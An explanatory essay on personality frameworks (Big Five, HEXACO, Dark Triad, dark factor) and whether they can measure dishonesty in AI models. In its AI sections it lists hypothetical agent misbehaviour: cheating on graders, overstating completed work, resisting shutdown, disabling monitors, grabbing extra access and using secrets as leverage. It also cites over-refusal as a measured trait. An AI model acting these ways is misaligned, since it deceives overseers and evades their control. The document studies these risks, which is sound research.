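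A recent comparison favours the Big Five as a general tool and HEXACO for predicting misconduct. In *Study Report*, Over gave 343 Americans questions for both models, with 102 scored statements for each. The sixth factor explained less than half as much additional variance as the fifth, and a seventh or eighth would have added almost as much as the sixth. Across 66 life outcomes, average prediction accuracy was 0.191 for the Big Five and 0.198 for HEXACO (on a scale where 1 is perfect), a difference that could easily be due to chance. HEXACO scored 0.14 on both past arrests and the use of physical force, and 0.09 on cheating on a partner, while the Big Five scored zero on all three.

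The drop after the fifth factor is weaker evidence than it looks, because the mix of statements reflects what the researchers chose to ask. Over's team started from its own Big Five test, though it added many statements about honesty and related traits. The results on misconduct are also fragile. Only about 18 participants reported an arrest, and an accuracy of 0.14 corresponds to 2% of the variance.

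Part of the dispute is nearly settled. Short Big Five questionnaires miss much of Honesty-Humility, and researchers on both sides now act on this. Big Five researchers have added an honesty facet to a revised Big Five Inventory, as Lee, Ashton and de Vries (2022) describe in *Examining the expanded Agreeableness scale of the BFI-2*. Where to put anger is largely a matter of rotation, so more data of the same kind will not decide it. Whether honesty is a sixth factor or a large part of the fourth is still open, but the answer matters less to a safety researcher than a good measure of honesty. *Two, Five, Six, Eight (Thousand)* (2020), one of the commentaries on Ashton and Lee, recommends choosing a model that coherently treats the traits relevant to the question. For cheating and exploitation, this advice favours HEXACO over any short Big Five measure.

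### HEXACO in AI research

Feng, Fang and Evans (2026), in *The Illusion of Debiasing*, chose HEXACO over the Big Five mainly because they consider Honesty-Humility directly relevant to AI safety, ethical alignment and deception. They told three older models to act as someone high or low in one of the six traits, gave them the 100-statement questionnaire, and tested whether the persona changed the models' social biases. An earlier study by Wang and colleagues had found that personas high in Agreeableness and Honesty-Humility could reduce measured bias and toxicity, although some of the apparent improvement in tone came from excessive flattery.

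Feng and colleagues found that persona prompts generally moved the models' questionnaire scores in the intended direction, but high Honesty-Humility did not consistently make the models less biased. On questions where the correct answer was always "unknown", the low Honesty-Humility persona raised the average bias score of LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small open model, to 54.5 on a scale from −100 to 100, the highest average of any persona tested.

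None of their tasks measured lying or cheating, even though deception was one of their reasons for choosing HEXACO. Their choice therefore rests on research in people, where the evidence that Honesty-Humility predicts dishonest behaviour is fairly strong. Their results don't show whether a model with a high Honesty-Humility score would deceive its users less.

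## The case for the Dark Triad and the dark factor

Much of what the Big Five and HEXACO cover is of little use to a researcher who only wants to know who lies and exploits others. That researcher could start with harmful traits instead. The Dark Triad is a short list of such traits, and the dark factor is an attempt to explain what they have in common.

### Three traits and their questionnaires

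Machiavellianism comes from social psychology. Richard Christie chose statements from Machiavelli's books and found that people who agreed with them were more likely to behave in a cold and manipulative way, in the laboratory and outside it. The other two Dark Triad traits, narcissism and psychopathy, come from clinical psychology. In 1979, Raskin and Hall adapted narcissistic personality disorder into a milder, non-clinical trait that kept its grandiosity, entitlement, dominance and sense of superiority. Robert Hare built a psychopathy questionnaire from statements that separated diagnosed psychopaths from other people. The central features of psychopathy are impulsivity, thrill-seeking, low empathy and low anxiety.

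Paulhus and Williams (2002), in *The Dark Triad of personality*, measured all three traits to test a claim that they were the same trait in ordinary people. Among 245 students, the correlations between the three ranged from 0.25 to 0.50. The highest, between psychopathy and narcissism, rose only to 0.61 after correction for measurement error. Low Agreeableness was the only Big Five trait that all three shared. Paulhus and Williams concluded that the traits overlap but are distinct enough to measure separately.

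They also asked the students how familiar they were with 90 people, events and things, a fifth of which did not exist. Narcissistic students claimed to know more of the made-up items (r = 0.17) and overestimated their own intelligence (r = 0.24), while Machiavellian students did neither. The same test would be easy to give to a language model, but a model that claims to know a made-up item is probably not trying to impress anyone.

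Later experiments found other differences. According to Paulhus Lab's *Dark Personalities*, insults provoke narcissists to aggression and physical threats provoke psychopaths, but neither provokes Machiavellians. *The dark core and honesty-humility* (Stefanek, Flakus and colleagues, 2025) cites research on strategic games in which players compete to control resources. Machiavellians did better than others, and psychopaths did worse because they neglected the downsides of their moves. This supports the idea of an organised kind of exploiter, even though Vize and colleagues found that questionnaires for Machiavellianism and psychopathy mostly pick out the same people.

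Each trait has its own full-length questionnaire, but many researchers use the Short Dark Triad, which has nine statements per trait:

| Trait | Full-length questionnaire | Statement from the Short Dark Triad |
|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | Mach-IV (20 statements) | "I like to use clever manipulation to get my way" |
| Narcissism | Narcissistic Personality Inventory (40 forced choices) | "I know that I am special because everyone keeps telling me so" |
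| Psychopathy | Self-Report Psychopathy scale (31 statements in 2002) | "It's true that I can be mean to others" |

The short version's narcissism scale mostly measures grandiosity and a taste for authority, and largely misses the aggressive, exploitative side of the trait. An AI assistant that confidently describes its own abilities could therefore score as a narcissist without being any more likely to take advantage of its user.

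The Triad lists only harmful traits, so someone who scores low on all three could be kind, timid, lazy or careless with other people's files. The list also has no natural end. Paulhus and others added sadism, which Paulhus Lab describes as an appetite for hurting others, and psychologists have also proposed spitefulness, egoism, greed, moral disengagement and psychological entitlement. Many of these differ only subtly, so they may be versions of a single trait.

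### The dark factor

Morten Moshagen, Benjamin Hilbig and Ingo Zettler proposed in 2018 that every dark trait is a "flavoured" version of a single disposition, which they called the dark factor, or D. Hilbig and Zettler had run the dictator-game experiments that support Honesty-Humility, so they knew the rival explanation well.

The dark factor (D) is defined as a tendency to maximise one's own utility at other people's expense, accompanied by beliefs that justify doing so. Utility means anything a person values, such as money, status, pleasure or a feeling of superiority. The cost to others can be material, emotional or physical, and the person may disregard it, accept it or deliberately provoke it. Moshagen, Zettler and Hilbig (2019), in *Measuring the Dark Core of Personality*, use these attitudes to tell dark traits apart. Psychopaths may hardly notice the harm they do, Machiavellians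 notice it but don't care, and sadists enjoy it.

Almost any belief can serve as the justification. Some people think they are entitled to more than others are, some see the world as a competitive jungle, and some think that stupid people deserve to be exploited. A bookkeeper who embezzles because "everyone here is on the take" fits the definition well, but she would fit it less well if she thought the same theft was indefensible.

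Moshagen and colleagues compare D to g, the general factor of intelligence. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and g is the name for whatever the tests have in common. Similarly, people who agree with spiteful statements tend to agree with entitled or manipulative ones. To separate this common part from what is peculiar to each trait, the team used a bifactor model, in which each answer has three sources:

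answer = a × D + b × S + error

S is a factor specific to one trait, such as spitefulness, and a and b are the statement's loadings on D and S. The model assumes that D and the specific factors are uncorrelated, and statements about different traits can correlate only through D. If the answers and factors all have a variance of 1, that correlation is the product of the statements' a loadings. Statements about the same trait also share S, which adds the product of their b loadings. If every statement has an a of 0.6 and a b of 0.4, a statement about spitefulness and one about entitlement correlate at 0.36, and two statements about spitefulness correlate at 0.52. Researchers estimate the loadings from the observed correlations.

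A general factor like D appears whenever all the answers correlate positively, whatever the reason. One possible reason is that some people agree with nearly every statement. Agreeing raised the dark score on 83 of the 93 statements in the 2018 research, so this habit could have inflated D. Moshagen and colleagues later reworded about a third of a new pool of 184 statements to balance it. They then used data from more than 165,000 people to select scales of 70, 35 and 16 statements. Most of these people were volunteers who had read about D in the news and wanted to know their own score, so the sample is better for choosing statements than for estimating how common dark personalities are.

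The main evidence for D as a lasting disposition comes from a study in which 1,261 German adults answered questionnaires on nine dark traits in 2014, and 470 of them answered again in 2018. Their rank order on D was highly stable. Their D scores in 2014 also predicted their scores on individual dark traits in 2018, often about as well as their 2014 scores on those traits did. Across studies by the same team, the specific traits rarely improved on D's predictions, particularly for behaviour. *The Dispositional Essence of Proactive Social Preferences* (Hilbig et al., 2022) cites several studies in which D predicted behaviour that benefits people at others' expense.

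These results justify using D as a summary score. They are weaker evidence that D produces the individual traits, because an average of many overlapping traits would also be stable and predict each of them.

### Is the dark core just low Honesty-Humility?

Supporters of HEXACO thought their model already included the common core of the Dark Triad, as low Honesty-Humility. In a sample of 164 people, Lee and Ashton (2004) found that Honesty-Humility correlated at −0.72 with psychopathy, −0.57 with Machiavellianism and −0.53 with narcissism. In 2018 Hodson and colleagues, a team that included Lee and Ashton, reported a latent correlation of −0.95 between Honesty-Humility and the Triad's common factor, or 90% shared variance. They concluded that the core of the Triad is almost entirely low Honesty-Humility. Paulhus, who helped create the Triad, was sympathetic, and Paulhus and Klaiber noted that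 sadism is also associated with low Honesty-Humility.

Hodson and colleagues used the Short Dark Triad, so their result might have reflected that questionnaire's narrow content. Stefanek and colleagues repeated the analysis with longer questionnaires and 677 Polish participants, most of them young women. The simple correlation between the Triad and Honesty-Humility was −0.71 and the latent correlation was −0.91, so the large overlap does not depend on the short questionnaire.

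Stefanek and colleagues nevertheless argue that the two are different, because only the dark core predicted vengefulness when they put both in the same model. This evidence is weak, because the estimated effect of 0.32 had a confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.65, and the effects of two predictors that overlap so heavily are hard to separate. One would also expect this result under HEXACO, which classifies forgiveness under Agreeableness.

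Two meta-analyses from 2020 point to a smaller overlap. Schreiber and Marcus (2020), in *The Place of the "Dark Triad" in General Models of Personality*, fitted structural models to pooled correlations. Honesty-Humility loaded −0.69 on the Triad's common core, against −0.39 for HEXACO Agreeableness and −0.17 for Conscientiousness. Squaring −0.69 gives 48% shared variance, which leaves much more room for other traits than the 90% figure does, although the two come from different kinds of model and are not strictly comparable. In the other meta-analysis, Howard and Van Zandt found that Honesty-Humility and the Triad have many of the same correlates but do not overlap perfectly. They think the two share a theoretical basis but are not redundant. McLarnon and Tarraf (2021) found that Honesty-Humility was related at least as strongly to what is specific to Machiavellianism as to the common core.

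D covers more than the core of the Triad, so it has more room to differ from Honesty-Humility. In *Theoretical and empirical dissociations between the Dark Factor of Personality and low Honesty-Humility* (2021), Horsten, Moshagen and colleagues compared the two in four studies and found about 66% shared variance overall. They liken this overlap to that between foot length and body weight, which correlate at around 0.8 but are plainly different things.

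Their first study used the German data from 2014 and 2018. For each dark trait, they removed that trait's statements from D, then measured how much D and Honesty-Humility each improved on the other's prediction of the trait. D added 14 percentage points of explained variance on average, and Honesty-Humility added 7. D was far better for spitefulness and psychopathy, while Honesty-Humility was better for entitlement, self-interest and the grandiose side of narcissism. The comparison favours D somewhat, because a score built from eight dark-trait questionnaires has an advantage in predicting a ninth.

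The other three studies tested differences that follow from the definitions. The table gives latent correlations:

| Outcome | Participants | D | Low Honesty-Humility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desire for social recognition | 313 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Giving up money to hurt a stranger | 313 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Distrust | 508 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Seeing the world as threatening | 508 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Callousness | 485 | 0.86 | 0.54 |
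| Empathic concern | 485 | −0.76 | −0.41 |

The results on distrust matter most to the theory because they concern the justifying beliefs. Low Honesty-Humility involves only one kind of justification, the feeling that you are superior and deserve more. D also includes the belief that other people are out to get you, which makes exploiting them first look like self-defence. Hilbig and colleagues had found in earlier experiments that people low in Honesty-Humility exploit others because they are tempted to, not because they fear being exploited. Two people might therefore cheat a business partner equally often, one from temptation and the other from fear, and a reassuring contract would change the behaviour of only the fearful one.

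The gap for callousness is larger but less informative. Disregard for others is part of the definition of D, and D's questionnaires measure it directly. HEXACO places empathy under Emotionality, so the full set of six HEXACO scores already captures some of this information. D also correlates at −0.45 with HEXACO Agreeableness and −0.32 with Conscientiousness, so much of D looks like a blend of existing dimensions. Horsten and colleagues accept this and do not propose D as a seventh factor. Distrust is harder to place in HEXACO than callousness or vengefulness, so it is the better argument for keeping D.

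The team's only prediction about behaviour failed. Participants divided points between themselves and a stranger, with 100 points worth €5, and could give up some of their own to reduce the stranger's share. The team had registered in advance that D would predict this spite better than Honesty-Humility, but it did not, and the two together explained only 4% of the variance. The researchers suggest that hurting a stranger gave participants little pleasure because they could not see the stranger suffer. That may be right, but the clearest differences between D and low Honesty-Humility in these four studies still come from questionnaires rather than behaviour.

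The antagonism account, in which D is low Agreeableness, is closer to the HEXACO view than it sounds. If the same core correlated at −0.90 with broad Agreeableness and −0.95 with Honesty-Humility, those two would have to correlate at 0.72 or more. This is only a rough guide, because the teams measured different cores. But the broad Agreeableness scale included statements from Honesty-Humility, so all three camps are partly measuring the same content under different names. In practice, the choice is mostly about emphasis, with Honesty-Humility giving more weight to greed and status, and D to callousness, hostility and excuses.

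### Dark traits as a model of misalignment

The definition of D resembles a common picture of misaligned AI, in which a system pursues some objective and gives no weight to anything else. Without hating anyone, an agent told to free up disk space might delete a colleague's only backup because its objective didn't include preserving it. This is the "disregarding" version of D. The definition also doesn't specify what counts as utility, so it could cover a model that pursued a high test score at somebody's expense.

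The word "own" in the definition is hard to apply to AI agents. The bookkeeper steals for herself, while an overeager coding agent usually breaks rules to finish the user's task. If finishing the task counts as the agent's own utility, then almost any goal-directed system maximises its own utility, including a harmless one. The useful parts of the definition would be the disregard for harm and the justifying beliefs, which researchers can at least look for in AI agents. OpenAI describes agents that treat anything not clearly forbidden as allowed. This sounds a little like a justifying belief, though it may only be a habit.

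Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) make the case for the Triad itself in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*. A model organism is an AI model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study it under controlled conditions. Lulla and colleagues argue that dark traits in people are associated with behaviours that developers want to avoid, such as strategic deception and manipulation. Psychologists also already have questionnaires and behavioural tasks for these traits, so AI researchers would not have to invent their own.

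Their third argument is about empathy. AI developers have concentrated on cognitive empathy, the ability to work out what others feel, rather than affective empathy, the capacity to share the feeling. Lulla and colleagues worry that a system that can tell when someone is vulnerable, but is not moved by it, could use the knowledge to manipulate that person, as people with dark personalities do.

The researchers first tested people, to get a human pattern to compare with the models they later fine-tuned on questionnaire items. They gave 318 adults the Short Dark Triad, an empathy questionnaire, gambling tasks, moral dilemmas and games involving deception. In one game, participants played an attacker trying to take over computer resources by stealth. Affective dissonance, an inappropriate emotional response such as pleasure at someone else's pain, was the empathic deficit that most connected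 the three dark traits.

This finding also shows why the human pattern might not transfer to AI systems. If inappropriate feelings hold the dark traits together in people, there is no obvious reason for the traits to go together in a system without those feelings. The argument from missing empathy has a similar problem. If no language model has affective empathy, its absence may be a risk in all of them, but it cannot explain why some models deceive users more than others.

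Much of the Triad's other content assumes a human emotional life as well. Narcissism involves vanity and a need for admiration, and psychopathy involves thrill-seeking and a lack of anxiety. Paulhus and Williams suspected that this fearlessness, combined with disagreeableness, makes psychopaths the most treacherous of the three. But an agent doesn't seem to need any of these traits to forge a user's approval. Machiavellianism is easier to apply to such an agent because it is mainly about strategy.

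The dark factor (D) avoids part of the objection because Moshagen and colleagues treat the assertive side of narcissism and the disinhibition in psychopathy as specific to those traits, not as part of D. But D's five themes are callousness, deceitfulness, narcissistic entitlement, sadism and vindictiveness, and only deceitfulness has a clear meaning for a system that may have no feelings or grudges. Agreeing with the questionnaire statement "I feel sorry if things I do upset people" lowers a D score, and a model trained to sound warm would probably agree with it regardless of how it behaved.

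## The case against using any human taxonomy for AI

Some dark-trait statements presuppose feelings, but this is only part of a wider problem. Psychologists built the Big Five, HEXACO and the Dark Triad by studying people, and an AI agent may differ from a person in ways that make all three poor guides to its behaviour. Four separate arguments support this conclusion, based on the vocabulary behind the taxonomies, the population they describe, the content of their questionnaires and the effects of training.

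### Words for differences between people

The lexical hypothesis is about differences that people noticed in other people. English speakers have had centuries to find words for traits like stinginess, but only a few years to find one for a program's tendency to tamper with the test that marks its work. A taxonomy built from adjectives leaves out any tendency that has no adjective, even an important one.

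The vocabulary also shapes questionnaires. *The Next Big Five Inventory (BFI-2)* describes how the original Big Five Inventory grew out of a checklist of 300 adjectives. Expert judges picked those that were clearly relevant to one of the five factors, which excluded any adjective that fitted none of them. Tests on observers' ratings refined the selection to about 100, and the designers expanded these into short phrases.

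The problem with human taxonomies may be how they group behaviour, more than which words they lack. English already has "two-faced" and "sycophantic", and people who behave well only in front of witnesses are common enough that Hilbig and Zettler could detect them with two money games. HEXACO puts fairness that depends on the threat of punishment under Honesty-Humility, along with greed and vanity, because these go together in people. A model might adjust its behaviour to tests without being greedy or vain, and HEXACO has no separate scale for that.

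### What counts as an individual

Human personality factors summarise how traits vary across a population in which each person is clearly one individual. With AI, researchers have to choose what counts as an individual. In *MTI*, a set of behavioural tests for AI temperament, Jeong (2026) defines an agent as a "core" (the trained weights) plus a "shell" (the system prompt, tools and other settings). A new system prompt therefore makes a new agent, so one model could be thousands of individuals. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) count each model as one individual. They statistically remove the effects of the task and of the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, and they leave out checkpoints, the intermediate versions that developers save during training. In *Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations*,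 Mercer, Martin and Swatton (2025) count each persona as an individual, and obtained 310 from GPT-4 alone.

The choice can reverse a result. Suppose three models each play three personas, with these (invented) rates of cheating and lying:

| | Timid persona | Default persona | Blunt persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | cheats 5%, lies 15% | cheats 10%, lies 10% | cheats 15%, lies 5% |
| Model B | cheats 15%, lies 25% | cheats 20%, lies 20% | cheats 25%, lies 15% |
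| Model C | cheats 25%, lies 35% | cheats 30%, lies 30% | cheats 35%, lies 25% |

Cheating and lying have a correlation of 1 across the three models' averages, but −1 across the personas of any one model. If each of the nine combinations of model and persona counts as an individual, the correlation is 0.60. All three figures are correct, but a company choosing between models needs the first, and a company writing a system prompt for a model it already uses needs the second. Human taxonomies describe differences between people, so they are at best a guide to differences between models.

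In a study by Mercer and colleagues, whether GPT-4 seemed to have an honesty dimension depended on which characters it played. They had the model write short biographies, play each character, and rate itself in character on 1,710 adjectives. A strong dishonesty factor appeared with one set of characters, but no honesty factor appeared with another. The researchers think the most likely reason is that the second set of biographies contained only mild flaws, such as bad time management.

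A model's profile also varies with the setting in which it is measured. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your LLM, Your Style*, measured 20 patterns of behaviour in four settings: saying what the model itself would do, advising a user on an everyday matter, recommending a strategy for a task, and carrying out the task. Within a setting, the profiles were very stable, with an average correlation of 0.93 between random halves of the scenarios. Between first-person choices and task settings, the average fell to 0.63. That is still fairly high, and people also behave differently at home and at work. But a questionnaire puts a model in the first-person setting, while most of the harm that worries developers would come from carrying out tasks.

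### Money, status, fear and a body

Questionnaires also presuppose that the respondent lives a human life. *The HEXACO–60* (Ashton and Lee, 2009) presents a 60-statement version of the HEXACO questionnaire, with ten statements for Honesty-Humility. Six concern money, pay or expensive goods, and two more concern respect or status. All ten statements for Emotionality concern feelings such as worry, panic and the urge to cry.

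An obvious remedy is to rewrite the statements for agents. The table contains invented rewrites of eight statements. Three are from the HEXACO-60, three are from the revised Big Five Inventory (BFI-2), as listed on EMERGE's *Big Five Inventory-2* page, and two are from the Short Dark Triad (SD3), which appear in PsyToolkit's *Short Dark Triad* and *Modified order of the SD3 items*.

| Statement | Could an agent do this? | Version for an agent | Risk it would track |
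|---|---|---|---|
| HEXACO, Honesty-Humility: "I'd be tempted to use counterfeit money", if sure of getting away with it | Not literally | Copies a hidden answer key when nobody checks the logs | Cheating on tasks |
| HEXACO, Honesty-Humility: "I want people to know that I am an important person of high status" | Only as talk | Overstates the quality of its work | Deception |
| HEXACO, Emotionality: "When it comes to physical danger, I am very fearful" | No | Tries to prevent its own shutdown | Resisting oversight |
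| BFI-2, Conscientiousness: "Is persistent, works until the task is finished" | Yes | Looks for another way in after a login fails | Resisting oversight |
| BFI-2, Conscientiousness: "Can be somewhat careless" | Yes | Deletes a folder without checking the path | Accidental damage |
| BFI-2, Agreeableness: "Is suspicious of others' intentions" | Yes | Suspects that its task is a test | Behaving differently when tested |
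| SD3, Machiavellianism: "It's wise to keep track of information that you can use against people later" | Yes, if it has a memory | Saves a user's secrets and later uses them as leverage | Exploiting people |
| SD3, psychopathy: "I like to get revenge on authorities" | The act, but perhaps not the liking | Disables a monitor that blocked it | Resisting oversight |

Every statement can be adapted to an agent, but only those about counterfeit money, carelessness and useful secrets keep roughly their original meaning. Fearfulness doesn't make a person more dangerous, but its counterpart in an agent, trying to prevent its own shutdown, is a serious problem. An agent can suspect that it is being tested without changing its behaviour. An overeager agent might disable a monitor to finish a job without holding any grudge, and its persistence would raise its score on a Conscientiousness scale.

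Rewriting the statements also loses the evidence that justified borrowing the questionnaire. Ashton and Lee selected their 60 statements from a longer list because each was clearly related to the right factor. They then checked the result in samples of 936 students and 734 other adults, and every statement had its highest loading on its intended factor. A new statement about answer keys has no such evidence behind it. Researchers would have to collect that evidence from AI models, of which there are few, and the resulting questionnaire would keep little of the human taxonomy except the name of the factor.

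A facet's content can also change in subtler ways. Liu and colleagues turned several HEXACO facets, including sincerity and fairness, into scenarios with two options. They made both options equally sensible, which is a good way to keep a model from just picking the nicer one. But a choice between stealing an answer key and leaving it alone would not fit this design, so a fairness score from these scenarios may be weak evidence about cheating.

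As written, the 147 statements in the three questionnaires do not cover these risks:

- gaming a grader, for example by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem;
- acting differently when a task looks like a test (the statements about getting away with something concern unwatched behaviour, not the gap between watched and unwatched behaviour);
- taking more access or permissions than a task needs;
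- evading a monitor, or resisting correction or shutdown;
- reporting a task as finished when it is not, or leaving out that a tool failed.

Researchers could write new statements for all five. This would fix the coverage but would not show which factor the new statements belong to, or whether they belong together.

### Changing one tendency at a time

The fourth argument is that training may weaken the correlations between traits that human taxonomies rely on. Developers can reward a model for admitting failures without rewarding it for anything else, and aspects of Claude Mythos 5.1's honesty changed in opposite directions, which suggests that such tendencies can change separately. After enough training of this kind, a low rate of lying might no longer indicate a low rate of exploitation.

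There is little direct evidence on whether training changes some traits more than others. Jeong compared one Llama 3.1 model before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Three of the four temperament scores shifted, while sociality, the tendency to put effort into relationships without being told to, stayed about the same. Jeong treats this pattern as a hypothesis because it comes from a single pair of models.

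Jeong also tested nine small assistant models on two kinds of compliance: following formatting instructions and giving up an opinion under five rounds of pressure from the user. The correlation between them was 0.002, and Jeong calls the two fully independent. Nine models are too few to support that claim, because the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.66 to 0.67 and the true correlation could be substantial in either direction.

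Training might also remove variation. In Mercer and colleagues' study, GPT-4's characters in the first set all gave the same answer as one another on each of "sadistic", "murderous" and "homicidal". In the second set, the same was true of 44 adjectives, including "deceitful" and "untrustworthy". The researchers attributed this to safety training, although the mild biographies probably contributed. A trait that never varies cannot correlate with anything, so it disappears from a factor analysis, even though the same model might still deceive somebody while working as an agent.

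But teaching a model one specific fault sometimes makes it worse in unrelated ways, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The argument therefore shows only that correlations between human traits need not hold in AI models.

### The reply from human text

The best reply to these objections is that language models are more like people than they look. They learn from a vast amount of human writing, and developers then train them to play a human-like character. In novels, gossip and court reports, sly people are often greedy too. A model that has learned to continue such texts has learned which traits go together, so when it plays a character who cuts corners, it may also take on related traits, such as greed, even if it has no use for money.

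If this is right, human trait structure could carry over to models even though they have no bodies or money. Mercer and colleagues came closest to testing this. They repeated a 2004 study in which Ashton, Lee and Lewis Goldberg had 310 people rate themselves on 1,710 adjectives, but used the 310 GPT-4 characters instead of people and a slightly different list of words.

The match was partial. When the researchers extracted six components, only three were coherent. These resembled the low ends of Honesty-Humility, Extraversion and Agreeableness. Ten components worked better, but Emotionality split into three, one of which was mostly about gender, with "womanly" and "masculine" at opposite ends. "Sly", "sneaky" and "deceptive" all had loadings of at least 0.93 on the dishonesty component. The highest loading in the six-component solution was 0.91, compared with 0.66 in the human study, so the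 characters were more uniform than real people.

The dishonesty scores from GPT-4's adjectives largely matched questionnaire results from two other models. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Phi-4 played the same characters and filled in a HEXACO questionnaire, their Honesty-Humility scores correlated with the dishonesty scores at −0.77 and −0.85. For a small Llama model, the correlation was only −0.21.

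These results show that capable models know how people use trait words, but not that the models' own conduct has the same structure. A novelist can write a convincing swindler without swindling anyone, and GPT-4 was writing the characters as well as playing them. To support the reply, researchers would need to show that a model playing a sly character also cheats and exploits people when it works as an agent. The reply also makes the problem of the individual worse, because if traits belong to the character, a model that can play many characters has many trait profiles.

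### Taxonomies built for AI

Researchers who reject human taxonomies can try to build one from AI systems instead. Völkel, Schoedel and colleagues (2020) did this for voice assistants, before chatbots were common, in *Developing a Personality Model for Speech-based Conversational Agents Using the Psycholexical Approach*. They collected descriptions from an online survey, a laboratory experiment and 30,000 app reviews, and added a standard list of human trait adjectives. They then removed synonyms and unsuitable words, leaving 349 adjectives, which 744 people used to rate Siri, Alexa or Google Assistant. Analysis of the ratings gave ten factors, which did not match the Big Five. Some, such as "serviceable" and "artificial", have no obvious human counterpart.

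Three products can differ from one another along at most two dimensions, so most of the structure in the ten factors must come from differences between the raters rather than between the assistants. This may be why "deceitful" and "manipulative" ended up on the same factor as "clumsy" and "messy", since a user who is fed up with Alexa may agree with all four. *What Do We See in Them?* (2021) used the same approach explicitly to study how people perceive speech interfaces, which better describes what the approach measures.

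The "behavioural mode axes" of Liu and colleagues sound like a taxonomy for AI, but their 20 patterns come from human scales for Honesty-Humility, Conscientiousness, risk-taking, compliance and impulsivity. Each axis is a direction in a model's internal activations. For every scenario, the researchers wrote one rationale for each of two ways of behaving, recorded the model's average activations on both, and took the difference. They averaged these differences over many scenarios and scaled the result to a standard length. They could then steer the model by changing its activations as it ran:

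new activation = old activation + c × axis

A positive c pushes the model's choices towards one way of behaving, and a negative c towards the other. Axes made from final answers were more likely than those made from rationales to cause unrelated changes, such as a dismissive tone. The result is some evidence in favour of human scales, because it shows that patterns taken from them can correspond to something adjustable inside a model. But the same method might work for many other behaviours that a researcher can describe in contrasting pairs, so the result does not show that these 20 patterns are the right ones.

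Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, started from behaviours that the AI literature describes, such as refusing harmless requests and adding disclaimers nobody asked for. (Contreras also lists sycophantic agreement among the things human questionnaires leave out, but the HEXACO-60 has statements about flattering people at work and laughing at people's worst jokes.) Twenty-five models each answered 300 items 30 times. An analysis of the 240 direct statements gave five factors: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity.

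The five factors were stable when Contreras split the data in half, and none had a reliable correlation with a Big Five trait, although with 25 models only a large correlation would have been detectable. More worryingly, scores on the remaining 60 items, which described scenarios, ranked the models in an unrelated order (an average correlation of −0.07), even though Contreras had written those items to cover the same behaviours. The factors may therefore reflect how models describe themselves in one format, and their link to conduct is weak.

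Zhao and colleagues studied recorded agent runs rather than models' self-descriptions. They collected 345,667 runs and analysed a sample of 27,803 from 80 models. Another language model labelled every step with types of action, such as planning or analysing, and a word-counting program measured the agents' language. This produced 318 features. The researchers kept a feature only if it was stable within a task, ranked models similarly across tasks, and separated models from each other. Of the 79 features that passed, 31 described actions and 48 described language, and the team analysed the two groups separately.

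The study found six factors. "Planful" models announce what they will do next at almost every step, and "deliberate" ones analyse what they have just seen before acting. The other four (talkative, responsible, energetic and absolutist) describe how models write. This is good evidence that models have lasting dispositions across tasks, but none of the six factors is about cheating, deception or resisting oversight. Newer models score much lower on "responsible" (r = −0.68 with release date), but that factor measures the use of words such as "we", "you" and "please", so the lower scores don't show that newer models behave less responsibly.

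The risks are missing because the researchers did not measure them. The features record whether an agent planned and how it phrased things, but not whether it told the truth about the result. A feature for cheating would be easy to add but might not pass the filters. The sample has at most 30 runs for each combination of model, task and harness. If one model cheats in 1% of runs and another in 3%, 30 runs of each would contain an average of 0.3 and 0.9 cases, too few to rank the models reliably. A taxonomy of risks would need runs from tests that tempt agents to misbehave, so that misbehaviour is common enough to measure. Gray Swan's cheating benchmark is such a test, but it covers far fewer models.

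## Which framework predicts cheating in people

None of the taxonomies built from AI systems has a factor for cheating, so choosing between frameworks still depends on research with people. Psychologists can study cheating directly by letting people profit from a lie that can't be traced to them, then working out how many lied.

### The cheating paradigm

In a typical experiment, participants roll a die in private and report whether it landed on a chosen number. "Yes" earns them €5 and "no" earns nothing. No single "yes" proves a lie, because honest people also roll the right number now and then. But the experimenters know how often a fair die does this, so they can attribute any excess of "yes" answers to lying. Researchers call this design a cheating paradigm. Heck, Thielmann and colleagues (2018), in *Who lies?*, write the probability of a "yes" as

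P(yes) = d + (1 − d)p

Here d is the probability that a person is prepared to lie, and p is the chance that the die shows the winning outcome. The first term covers people who are prepared to lie, who say "yes" whatever the die shows, and the second covers honest people, who say "yes" only when they win. Rearranging gives d = (P(yes) − p) / (1 − p).

Estimates of d vary a lot between studies. In one study that Heck and colleagues included, 26.3% of 650 people claimed a win that had a 25% chance, which puts d at about 2%. In another, 74.2% of 472 people claimed a win that had a 50% chance, which puts d at 48%. The average d across 16 studies was 26.1%.

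This figure, d, includes people who would have lied but won and so didn't need to. If p is the chance of winning, the share who actually lie is (1 − p)d. With d at 26.1% and p at 25%, about 45% of participants would say "yes" and 20% would be lying. Because a "yes" is still slightly more likely to be true than false, the method is poor at identifying individual liars, though it is good at measuring groups.

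To find out whether a trait predicts lying, the researchers let d depend on the trait:

ln(d / (1 − d)) = b₀ + b₁ × trait

This equation and the first one are estimated together. If the trait is measured in standard deviations, e^b₁ is the odds ratio for a one-standard-deviation difference in the trait.

### Honesty-Humility against the other broad traits

Heck and colleagues reanalysed the raw data from the 16 studies, with 5,002 responses, mostly from German adults with an average age of about 41. The odds ratio for Honesty-Humility was 0.53, with a 95% interval from 0.47 to 0.60, so each additional standard deviation roughly halved the odds of being prepared to lie. The estimate of d was 38.1% for people one standard deviation below the mean and 14.8% for people one above it. If the chance of winning is 25%, the two groups would say "yes" at these rates:

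- low Honesty-Humility: 0.381 + 0.619 × 0.25 = 0.54
- high Honesty-Humility: 0.148 + 0.852 × 0.25 = 0.36

The gap between 54% and 36% is narrower than the gap between 38.1% and 14.8% because both groups contain honest winners. Analysing the "yes" answers directly, without correcting for luck, would give an odds ratio of about 0.70 per standard deviation. Many earlier studies did this and so underestimated the effect.

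The effect is still modest for screening individuals. Most people one standard deviation below the mean in Honesty-Humility are not prepared to lie, and the share who are passes 50% only at about two standard deviations below. *May the odds — or your personality — be in your favor* (Schild, Moshagen and colleagues, 2020) cites a meta-analysis by Zettler and colleagues that put the correlation between low Honesty-Humility and dishonest behaviour at 0.25, or about 6% of the variance.

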